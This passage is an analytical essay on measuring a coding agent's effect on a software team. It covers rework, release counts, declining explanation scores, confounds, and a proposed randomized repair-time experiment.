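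Reworked changes rose from 120 to 288. Changes that needed no rework rose from 880 to 1,312, or 49%, so rework explains only a small part of the gap between pull requests and releases. The rest of the extra code either made each release bigger or went into work that never reached customers. Counting finished features would show which of these happened.

The timing of the changes matters as much as the final column. Pull requests jumped immediately, then levelled off, while rework and explanations got worse every quarter. An evaluation after three months would have shown 45% more pull requests and almost no harm. If rework and explanations keep getting worse, the small gain in releases could disappear, as in the earlier break-even example.

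The 15-point drop in explanations is probably real. With 160 changes sampled each quarter, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about nine points, or slightly more because changes by the same engineer resemble each other. If the team had sampled only 40 changes a quarter, the margin would have been about 18 points, and the drop could have been due to chance.

The agent is probably letting engineers write code faster than the team can understand and review it. If so, the company has gained a little so far but is building up later work. If the team also started a new product in the first quarter, that could explain every row too. The product's code would be unfamiliar, its changes would be numerous and its early designs would need revising, with or without an agent. If teams still waiting for the agent show a similar pattern after starting new products in the same period, the agent is probably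 not the main cause. The company can make this comparison only for the first two quarters, so it has to save data from all its teams from the start.

Even if the agent caused the fall in explanations, the fall may be harmless, because an agent can search unfamiliar code in minutes. To find out, the company can time each of the 40 engineers as she fixes two real faults of similar size, using her usual tools, in components she didn't write. One fault is in a component whose recent changes the authors could explain, the other is in a component whose changes they couldn't, and a coin flip decides which she fixes first. The company pairs components of similar length and complexity, since people may be unable to explain a component because it is difficult. At about three hours per repair, the check takes 240 hours, or just over 1% of the engineers' working time in a quarter, and most of the faults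 needed fixing anyway.

If both kinds of repair take about as long and hold up equally well over the next 90 days, the company can accept lower explanation scores and focus on getting finished code to customers. If repairs in the unexplained components take twice as long, the team's present speed is creating extra work later, and it should require an explanation before merging, starting with the components where a failure would do the most damage. With 40 pairs, the check should detect a twofold difference but could easily miss one of 10%, so a company that finds no difference should repeat it with more teams before dropping the explanations.
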